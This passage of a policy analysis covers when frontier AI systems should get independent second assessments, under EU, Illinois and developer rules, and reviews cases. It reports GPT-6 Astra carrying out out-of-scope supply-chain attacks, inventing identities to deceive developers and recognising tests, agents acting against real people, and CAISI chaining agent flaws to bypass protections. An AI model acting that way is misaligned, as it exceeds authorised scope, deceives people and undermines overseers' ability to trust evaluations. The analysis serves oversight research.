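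| | Assessors agree (r = 5%) | Assessors disagree (r = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat potential (L = 5) | **None** (lighter check −0.32, full −1.75) | **Check of methods** (lighter check +0.11, full −0.50) |
| High threat potential (L = 40) | **Check of assumptions** (lighter check +0.21, full −0.35) | **Full fresh assessment** (lighter check +3.26, full +7.90) |

When assessors disagree about a low-threat system, a reviewer can compare their prompts, tools and scoring rules. The comparison may explain the disagreement, as it largely did for ARC-AGI-3. When assessors agree about a high-threat system, there are no conflicting results to compare, so the reviewer does a key assumptions check instead. For Anthropic's CB-2 finding on Mythos 5.1, for example, the reviewer could question the token limit in the RNA design test. A reviewer can identify a doubtful assumption without running the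 model, but someone then has to test it, so a lighter check may lead to a full assessment.

A sufficiently dangerous system should get a full assessment even if nobody doubts the first one. The grid doesn't show this because it has only two levels of threat. With these numbers, a full assessment is the best choice once L passes about 9 for a disputed finding, or about 62 for an undisputed one.

Proposals for AI evaluation also match effort to risk. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue that higher-risk fields need more reliable methods, which can require more access to the model. Their paper is about who should design tests, not which systems should get a second assessment. *Frontier AI auditing* defines four levels of assurance, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

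Anthropic has also begun to sort its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, with access close to that of employees. The tiers cover what an evaluator may see and publish, so Anthropic would still need a rule for deciding which models get the most thorough assessment.

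### How scarce evaluators are

C depends heavily on how many qualified people are available. Money has become less of a constraint, at least for the best-known groups. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks, announced a $40 million funding round the same month.

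Smaller groups work with much less money. Founders Pledge, a charitable funder, lists two grants for work on AI manipulation: $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force. The funder says the EU AI Office has a mandate to enforce the relevant safety standards but lacks the capacity.

METR's staff has grown more slowly than its funding. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff when CNBC reported on it in October 2026. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Vals AI grew faster, from eight employees to about 30 during 2026.

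Evaluators need to be both skilled and independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in frontier models, including how evaluations can go wrong, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But many people with the right skills have worked for AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that they may own shares they can't sell for some time.

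Thorough assessments take up a large part of this small workforce. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported the placement of six METR employees at Anthropic. They make up more than 12% of METR's full-time staff. Apollo Research has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it with about eight more weeks in early 2027.

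Other outsiders have had less time. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Delegating to agents lowers C, but it may also lower d.

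The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared how long outside evaluators had access to models before their release in 2025. The longest continuous access any evaluator had was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks at xAI. The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

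Because there are so few evaluators, C should include the value of the work they would otherwise have done. A system that passes the rule may still have to wait. If an assessment with a net benefit of 20 units takes ten weeks, a team would do better to use that time for five shorter assessments worth 6 units each, for a total of 30. Evaluators should therefore rank systems by net benefit per week, which favours lighter checks unless the threat potential is very high.

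### When nobody knows the numbers

An obvious objection to the rule is that nobody knows r, d or L. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said in the same NPR report that evaluations get less accurate as systems get more complex.

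Even a thorough second assessment may leave these numbers uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders know even less about how likely such an assessment is to catch an error, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

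But the rule doesn't always need precise numbers. If L is 1,000 and the other numbers stay as in the worked example, a second assessment is worth doing whenever r exceeds about 0.25%, so it doesn't matter whether r is 1% or 10%. If L is 5, r would have to exceed 40%. Many people who disagree about the exact risk could therefore still agree on what to do.

The cases in between need better estimates. Random checks of undisputed findings would help to estimate r. To estimate d, a developer could give evaluators models with deliberately hidden faults and count how many faults they find, although real faults may be harder to detect. L is probably the hardest to estimate. It is safer to use L to compare systems on the same scale than as an absolute figure, because doubling every system's L wouldn't change which one has the highest expected loss.

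### Whether the first assessor relaxes

Another objection is that a developer may test less carefully if it knows someone else will check the result. Marchio records a similar concern among officials in the 1970s. One, who was sceptical of a formal devil's advocate, thought that the head of each production office should be responsible for having findings challenged.

In the worked example, assessors miss 40 dangerous systems if there are no second assessments, but only 8 if every clean result gets one. Even if the first assessor puts in less effort and misses 30% of dangerous systems instead of 20%, only 12 get past both assessors.

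The benefit is much easier to lose when second assessments are rare. If evaluators recheck a random tenth of the clean results, about 37 dangerous systems go undetected. If the first assessor's miss rate then rises from 20% to 22%, that number rises to slightly more than 40, which is worse than having no second assessments. A developer has less reason to rely on a check that probably won't happen, but it might still take less care if it overestimates the chance of one.

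Making developers submit their findings before any random draw would also help. Publishing the errors that second assessors find would give developers another reason to be careful. The selection is harder to keep secret with embedded assessors, because the developer knows they are there. In that case, the developer should remain fully responsible for its first assessment, and the evaluators should record how thorough it was.

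### Assessing every large developer

Some people would skip the selection and assess every large developer. That would be simpler, and companies couldn't avoid scrutiny by reporting a low threat or hiding a disagreement. Illinois takes a similar approach to compliance audits, which large developers must commission from 2028. Assessing every large developer would also make companies easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month.

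Developers could pay for broader coverage. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At 2025 spending levels, each top company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million.

Finding the people would be harder. Six companies signed the White House accord on outside evaluation in September 2026. If METR sent six people to each, as it has to Anthropic, it would need 36 people, and it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Other evaluators could share the work, but most are small too.

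The decision rule is compatible with a basic check of every large developer. The check could be light, like Wilson's requirement to report disagreements on every estimate, and evaluators could reserve full assessments for systems that qualify for one under the rule. The strongest models from the largest developers would probably qualify anyway because of their threat potential. But a requirement based only on company size would miss a university's virus-design model, and full assessments of every large company would leave evaluators less time to examine that model.

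## Rules and proposals for outside assessment of AI systems

Existing rules for outside assessment are much simpler than a calculation of expected loss. The EU makes outside testing the default for the riskiest general-purpose models and allows two exceptions. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers, mainly to check whether they follow their own safety procedures. Developers' own policies mostly let them decide whether to seek outside assessment.

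### The EU's default and its exceptions

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs must complete a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the EU market. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

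Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires testing by qualified outside evaluators as well as the developer's staff. The outside evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards, along with relevant training data and earlier test results. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. The testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it.

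This is a capability assessment rather than a compliance audit, because the outside evaluators test the model itself. However, the appendix doesn't require them to design their own tests, so rerunning the developer's tests might satisfy it.

Under the Code, a developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The European think tank interface recommended that a failed four-week search be the only exemption.

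The final Code also exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The developer judges this separately for each risk, so a new model might need outside tests for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

To use this exception, the developer first chooses a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before July 2025, when the Commission published the Code, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the developer built it. It then compares the two models, and the new one must meet three conditions:

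1. After looking for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it is.

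The wording varies slightly between copies. In the Commission's PDF, the differences to consider include the model's architecture and affordances, such as the tools it can use. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* leaves both out of that condition, but requires the benchmarks to measure general abilities as well as those relevant to the risk.

A smaller, cheaper version of a fully assessed model would usually qualify for the exemption, but it might not if the developer connected it to laboratory equipment that the assessed model couldn't control.

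The exception keeps evaluators from spending weeks on near-copies, but it relies on the developer's own quick tests. If those tests fail to draw out a new ability, the model will look similar to the old one when it isn't. The Code addresses this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information.

The developer also has to justify the exemption in its report to the AI Office. That report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it gets an interim one. The interim report must explain why the developer thinks the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the comparison with the reference model. The office might therefore not see the comparison until customers are already using the model.

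The reference model may also have had no outside testing. Models released before July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's full process, and later ones may have completed it without outside evaluators because the search for them failed. The older models should matter less over time, since a new frontier model is unlikely to score as low as one from early 2025. The Code also seems to prevent long chains of small improvements, because a model that used this exception to skip parts of the process hasn't completed it and so apparently can't become the next reference.

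If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time if the newer model shares the danger and is still on the market.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. Unless the similarity exception applies, an evaluator who suspects a problem can apply for access without waiting for the developer to commission a test.

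The chapter's lead drafters assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the AI Act's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or let developers contest it quickly. If hundreds of models did need outside evaluators, more developers would probably rely on the exception for those who search for an evaluator and fail to find one.

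### Audits of compliance in Illinois

Illinois uses developers' size to decide which ones must be audited. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

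From 2028, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year if it trains models above the law's compute threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that newly meets these conditions has 90 days to comply. Developers can't avoid the audit by concluding that their models are safe or resemble older ones.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the compute limit by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of audits should grow more slowly, because each developer needs one audit a year regardless of how many models it has.

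The audit covers the developer's frontier AI framework, the document in which a large developer defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk and explains how it will reduce the risks, protect unreleased models from theft and use outside evaluators. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the requirement as an audit of compliance with the Act's section on frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives it the same scope. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole Act.

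If a framework promises an outside cybersecurity test before every major release and the developer skips one, the auditor should report that. But a developer that runs the test badly may still have complied. Cooley expects the audits to involve judgments about model safety and whether safeguards work, so some auditors may look more closely. Even so, SB 315 doesn't clearly require anyone outside the company to measure what a model can do.

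Threat potential affects what the framework must cover, but not which developers need an audit. The Senate's version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Every large developer needs an audit, whether or not its models come close to causing that much harm.

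The law may still lead to more second assessments. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send the report to state officials. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing the catastrophic risks, so its customers and competitors would learn if it had used none.

### Other laws, bills and pledges

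Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York required independent audits when Illinois passed its law. Vietnam's AI law comes closer to requiring second assessments. According to Cooley, systems the law classifies as high-risk need audits, as well as independent testing before deployment and after significant changes.

California legislators have considered using incentives. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. Developers would have decided whether that protection was worth the trouble of an assessment. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with the state, but that alone wouldn't have made any developer hire one.

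Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Their promises cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor of internal controls would probably do work closer to the Illinois audit than to the testing in the EU Code.

### What developers promise in their own policies

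Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote three developers on their use of outside evaluators. OpenAI promises to work with them "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind includes external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate", and Anthropic uses the same phrase about outside tests of capabilities and alignment.

OpenAI's wording is slightly stronger because it implies that outsiders will test a model unless a practical obstacle prevents it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic could decide that a test was unnecessary even if a qualified evaluator was ready to start. But OpenAI also has a lot of freedom, since it sets the release schedule that determines whether a test is feasible. The EU's failed-search exception is stricter about what "available" means, because the developer must look for evaluators and notify the ones it finds.

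These phrases could also make the Illinois audits less useful. If a developer's framework promises outside testing "as appropriate", an auditor will struggle to show that the developer broke the promise.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a more definite rule. It requires outside review of a risk report if both the model is past the threshold for automating AI research and the report has major omissions. It makes sense to consider omissions, because the public can't check an argument it can't read. But a complete report on a model that could automate research wouldn't need a review, however worrying its findings, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requested one. The reviewers would examine Anthropic's reasoning and wouldn't have to run new tests.

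The companies' leaders have made broader promises about embedded assessments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed in September 2026 to giving outsiders ongoing access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-like access soon afterwards. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. With ongoing access, outsiders can begin without anyone first deciding that a particular model is dangerous, but someone still has to choose which of the company's many models and systems they examine.

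### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The proposed audits include model tests and compliance checks. They should ultimately cover the whole company, because an auditor who finds a flagship product safe may have missed a riskier internal model.

At AAL-1 (limited assurance), auditors usually spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They send requests to several versions of the model, with the filters on and off, but don't see its internal workings. They also read a few confidential documents and interview key staff. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation, but not to find abilities that take sophisticated elicitation or to confirm that staff do what the documents describe.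 Auditors at this level accept most of what the company tells them without checking it.

An AAL-2 audit provides moderate assurance and takes at least several months. The auditors can see part of the model's internal workings, samples of the training and testing logs, and the company's full safety arguments. They repeat some of the company's tests, investigate whether the model is deliberately underperforming, and confirm that customers get the model they tested. They can therefore expose careless work and cherry-picked results, and they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

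High assurance, AAL-3, requires a relationship between the auditors and the company that lasts for years. The auditors have complete access to all the company's models, can investigate anything that concerns them, and can read internal communications about safety. Someone other than the company has to pay them. They should be able to detect most concealment, including major training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. Someone who believed the company would exploit every opportunity to cheat would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

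AAL-4, very high assurance, is for that situation. Several independently chosen teams monitor the company continuously and inspect its sites without warning. They verify the computing hardware as well as the records, so the company can't hide even fairly small training runs. The remaining ways to cheat would be techniques unknown to the people who designed the checks, or undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography. *Frontier AI auditing* suggests that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need this level of confidence.

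In the decision rule, a higher level would raise both d, the chance of catching a missed danger, and C, the cost. The proposal's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Only AAL-1 was achievable in January 2026. In the proposal's forecast, AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of that year and, with large investments, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

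The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These could be defined, for example, as companies that produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the best in the world at the time. The proposal leaves the use of higher levels open, but they suit risks that people worry about more, or companies with strong incentives to cut corners. Such incentives are a useful addition to threat potential as a criterion because they affect the chance that the developer's account is wrong.

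### When embedded assessors should visit

The assurance levels mostly concern the depth of an assessment, but its timing also affects what an assessor can find. Charnock and colleagues think embedded assessments should ideally be continuous, because developers change their internal systems too quickly for assessors to keep up through occasional visits. US nuclear regulators, for example, keep at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. Bank regulators keep a permanent presence only at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, which is another example of selection by size.

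If evaluators can't be there all the time, they and the developer can arrange an *ad hoc* assessment when both think it would be useful. In METR's March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, for example, one METR employee spent three weeks on site attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, with only tentative plans for a follow-up. Ad hoc visits are easy to arrange and good for trying out new methods. Their main weakness is that a developer may be more eager to invite evaluators when it expects a good result.

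With *periodic* assessments, the evaluators return on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Nobody has to decide whether another visit is justified, and the evaluators can check whether the developer fixed the problems they found last time. But the developer has time to tidy up its documents before each visit. If it makes a dangerous change just after the evaluators leave, they may not find out for months.

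An *event-based* assessment starts when something specified in advance happens. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting one after a major increase in capabilities, an increase in a model's computing time or tools, a change to monitoring or to what AI agents may do, a serious incident, or evidence that a safeguard has failed. This directs scarce evaluators to the times when old findings are most likely to be out of date. But often only the developer can see that the event has happened, so evaluators depend on the developer to tell them. Some events also come too late to prevent harm. For example, METR and Redwood Research began their investigation at OpenAI only after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

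In an *unannounced* assessment, the developer knows that evaluators may come within a certain period, but not when. Nuclear and food inspectors use surprise visits because they are more likely to see normal working conditions. Such visits could be expensive for an AI company, which may need to vet the visitors, find staff to supervise them or even pause a large training run. Surprise is more useful for checking whether employees follow a monitoring procedure, since they might follow it more carefully if they expect an inspector. It matters less for testing whether a finished model can design a virus, because the model's ability doesn't depend on when the inspector arrives.

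As an interim arrangement, Charnock and colleagues recommend periodic reviews, with extra visits after important events. The periodic reviews would provide some scrutiny even if the developer failed to report an event.

### Whether disagreement can trigger an assessment

Wilson would have appointed a devil's advocate for an estimate that was unusually significant, clearly controversial or likely to do great harm if wrong. The AI rules mostly use conditions similar to those for significance and harm, and measure them by size or capability.

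| Rule or proposal | What triggers outside work | Who decides | What outsiders examine | What excuses the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Full risk assessment of a model with systemic risk | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | The model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards | A similarly safe or safer reference model, or a failed search for evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compute and revenue, every year from 2028 | The law | Compliance with the framework requirements | Falling below either limit |
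| OpenAI's policy | A model that needs testing | The developer | The model | No evaluator available, or a test that isn't feasible |
| Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies | The developer's view that outside tests are appropriate | The developer | The model | The developer's view that they aren't |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The AI research threshold together with major omissions | The policy, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's reasoning | Not meeting both conditions, unless the Trust requests a review |
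| AI Assurance Levels | How close a company is to the best in the world | Left open | Models, hardware and company practices | Left open |
| Event-based embedded assessment | A major change or incident | Developer and evaluator together | Internal systems and practices | No agreed event |

None of these rules or proposals makes a dispute between competent assessors a trigger by itself. A size threshold has the advantage of applying even when everyone agrees that a developer's models are safe, so it provides something like the automatic challenge that Colby wanted after October 1973. But Illinois can't use its audit requirement to investigate a disputed model from a company with $400 million in revenue, however serious the dispute.

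In the embedded proposal, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could publish unresolved disagreements alongside their findings, and recommend that serious or unresolved concerns go to the company's board or another oversight body. This resembles Wilson's written report to the director, but it helps only once an assessment is under way.

The EU Code could allow a disagreement to trigger a second assessment. If a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for a model's safety has been materially weakened, it must repeat any parts of the risk assessment that no longer hold and update its report to the AI Office. The Code's examples include better testing methods and other signs that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. If a university team used a new method to get a released model to plan an attack that the developer had thought the model couldn't plan,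 that should count, and the new assessment would generally need outside evaluators again.

Disagreement could also matter before a release. A model doesn't qualify as similarly safe if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are materially higher than the reference model's. If an outside evaluator had early access and showed that the new model could do something dangerous that the reference model couldn't, the developer would find it hard to keep the exemption. But the developer still judges whether the evidence is good enough, and the Code doesn't require it to tell the AI Office about objections from its own staff. Under Wilson's plan, the officer responsible for an estimate had to report the main disputes even when he thought the dissenters were wrong.

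## What second assessments of AI systems have found

In late 2024, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the Claude evaluation on 19 November and the o1 evaluation on 18 December. In October, AISI had written that the science was too new for outside tests to certify a system as safe, but that they could check developers' claims and give a fuller picture of the risks.

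Outsiders have tested many models since then, but much of their work doesn't check a developer's own conclusions, as a second assessment in the strict sense would. In July 2026, for example, the two institutes compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed American models and found that it trailed them in cyber capability.

Five cases come closer to a second assessment. In three of them, outsiders examined questions that OpenAI had already answered about GPT-6 Astra: how dangerous it was in cybersecurity, how dangerous it was in biology, and whether it stayed within its instructions. The other two concern the protections on earlier OpenAI products. By contrast, the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face and METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic both covered new questions. Charnock and colleagues report that the pilot found several previously unknown weaknesses in how Anthropic monitored its internal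 agents.

### A Critical finding in cybersecurity

By 1 September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A second assessment of that finding could therefore show that the rating was too high, but not that it was too low.

Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had not found. It still failed most medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top class. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists Irregular's work among the expert tests OpenAI used in its own evaluation, so Irregular was supplying evidence for the first assessment as well as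 checking it.

AISI provided a more independent check on 1 December, when it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into on all 12 attempts. Engadget reported that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The original GPT-6 Astra also broke in on every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

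An assessor that allowed fewer tokens per run might have concluded that OpenAI had raised a false alarm. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. In a test on another simulated network, AISI gave some older models at most 10 million. That limit would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they succeeded.

AISI's test resembles the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that covers new kinds of attack, though AISI did not set out to apply that threshold. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they developed new techniques to achieve it.

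The target was easier to break into than a real one, though. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

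The result supports OpenAI's classification but doesn't fully establish it. OpenAI didn't need to change the classification because it already treated both Astra models as Critical. The result did affect decisions outside OpenAI, because the Centre advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### A biology finding that the outside tests could not settle

OpenAI's system card reports four current tests of whether Astra had also reached Critical in biology, and Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all of them. In one, the model had to predict how mutations would change the function of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and a threshold of 0.60. On two of the others, it did about as well as Sol. OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary and difficult to set. For three of them, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

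SecureBio had four business days to test the model. OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release version, a version trained to answer any request, and two versions with safeguards. OpenAI also turned off the production filters for the capability tests.

SecureBio found a mixture of progress and stagnation. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. It scored 65.9% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, slightly below Sol's 66.5%, and did clearly worse than Sol on a third test. These percentages leave out questions the model refused to answer.

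The largest gains came on longer projects. When SecureBio asked the models to rebuild six biological AI tools from published papers, the unrestricted version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could design usable proteins within the time and computing limits. On a test of getting past DNA-order screening, Astra's average score was almost the same as Sol's, but it gave the first answer to earn full marks. SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would be efficient or reliable in practice.

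These results are consistent with OpenAI's, because a model can get better at carrying out a long project on a computer without getting much better at predicting what will happen in a laboratory. But they don't confirm that Astra was below Critical, because neither a high score on a virology test nor a rebuilt research tool corresponds to any point on OpenAI's scale. To check the finding, a second team would need to decide for itself what a Critical model could do and test for that.

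Four business days is very little time for such work. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing it was trying out. The lightest is automated testing, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. The second adds manual work and takes one to two weeks. The most thorough, which can include experiments with human participants, can take several weeks. SecureBio did some manual evaluation in the four days, but a question about the most dangerous biological abilities seems to belong in the top tier.

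### Whether Astra stayed within its instructions

OpenAI also concluded that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In one of the company's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

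AISI tested a pre-release version and got the opposite ranking. Its simulation let the models carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker puts harmful code into software that other people rely on, although this was outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

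Both sets of results could be accurate, because the conditions differed. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI designed to block this behaviour. Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, and the simulation sent a vague automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The two older models never asked. A clear refusal might have lowered Astra's rate, but the vague reply can't explain all the attacks, because Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

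Neither team measured how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. AISI's main concern about its own results was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation. Apollo Research found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might attack more readily because it thinks nobody can get hurt. It is therefore unclear whether the results overstate or understate this behaviour, and by how much.

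AISI showed that OpenAI's claim was too broad. Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack in one setting, so it doesn't stay within its instructions more reliably in every setting. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September even though it already had outside findings of this kind. Its system card described them, but Socket points out that the launch announcement didn't. The release may still have been reasonable, since customers would get the model with its filters on. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests. The card now warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

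AISI had already seen a similar failure in one of its own tests. While it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. Experience like this helps evaluators decide what to look for, but AISI says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown remains an open problem. The incident also means that the cost C in the decision rule should include the harm an assessment could itself cause.

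### Protections on two earlier products

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, examined ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The product can use a computer and log in to websites for a customer. OpenAI had done its own security testing and gave CAISI early access so the team could learn how the system worked. CAISI then attacked the released version.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in one of the company's AI agents. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the customer online. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with another kind of attack and got past those protections about half the time.

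CAISI, the second assessor, nearly reached the same wrong conclusion as OpenAI. If CAISI had stopped after its initial analysis, people could have taken its verdict as confirmation that the product was secure. Instead it corrected OpenAI's view, and OpenAI describes the exercise as one of several that led to security improvements.

The second assessment of GPT-5.5 didn't get far enough to confirm or correct anything. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had found the model to be among the strongest it had tested on cyber tasks. A weakness in the model's safeguards could therefore matter a lot. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity ways of getting round the cyber safeguards.

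But AISI could not properly test that final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), which argued that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on. The outside testers in OpenAI's campaigns provide some additional evidence, but OpenAI organised and reported their work.

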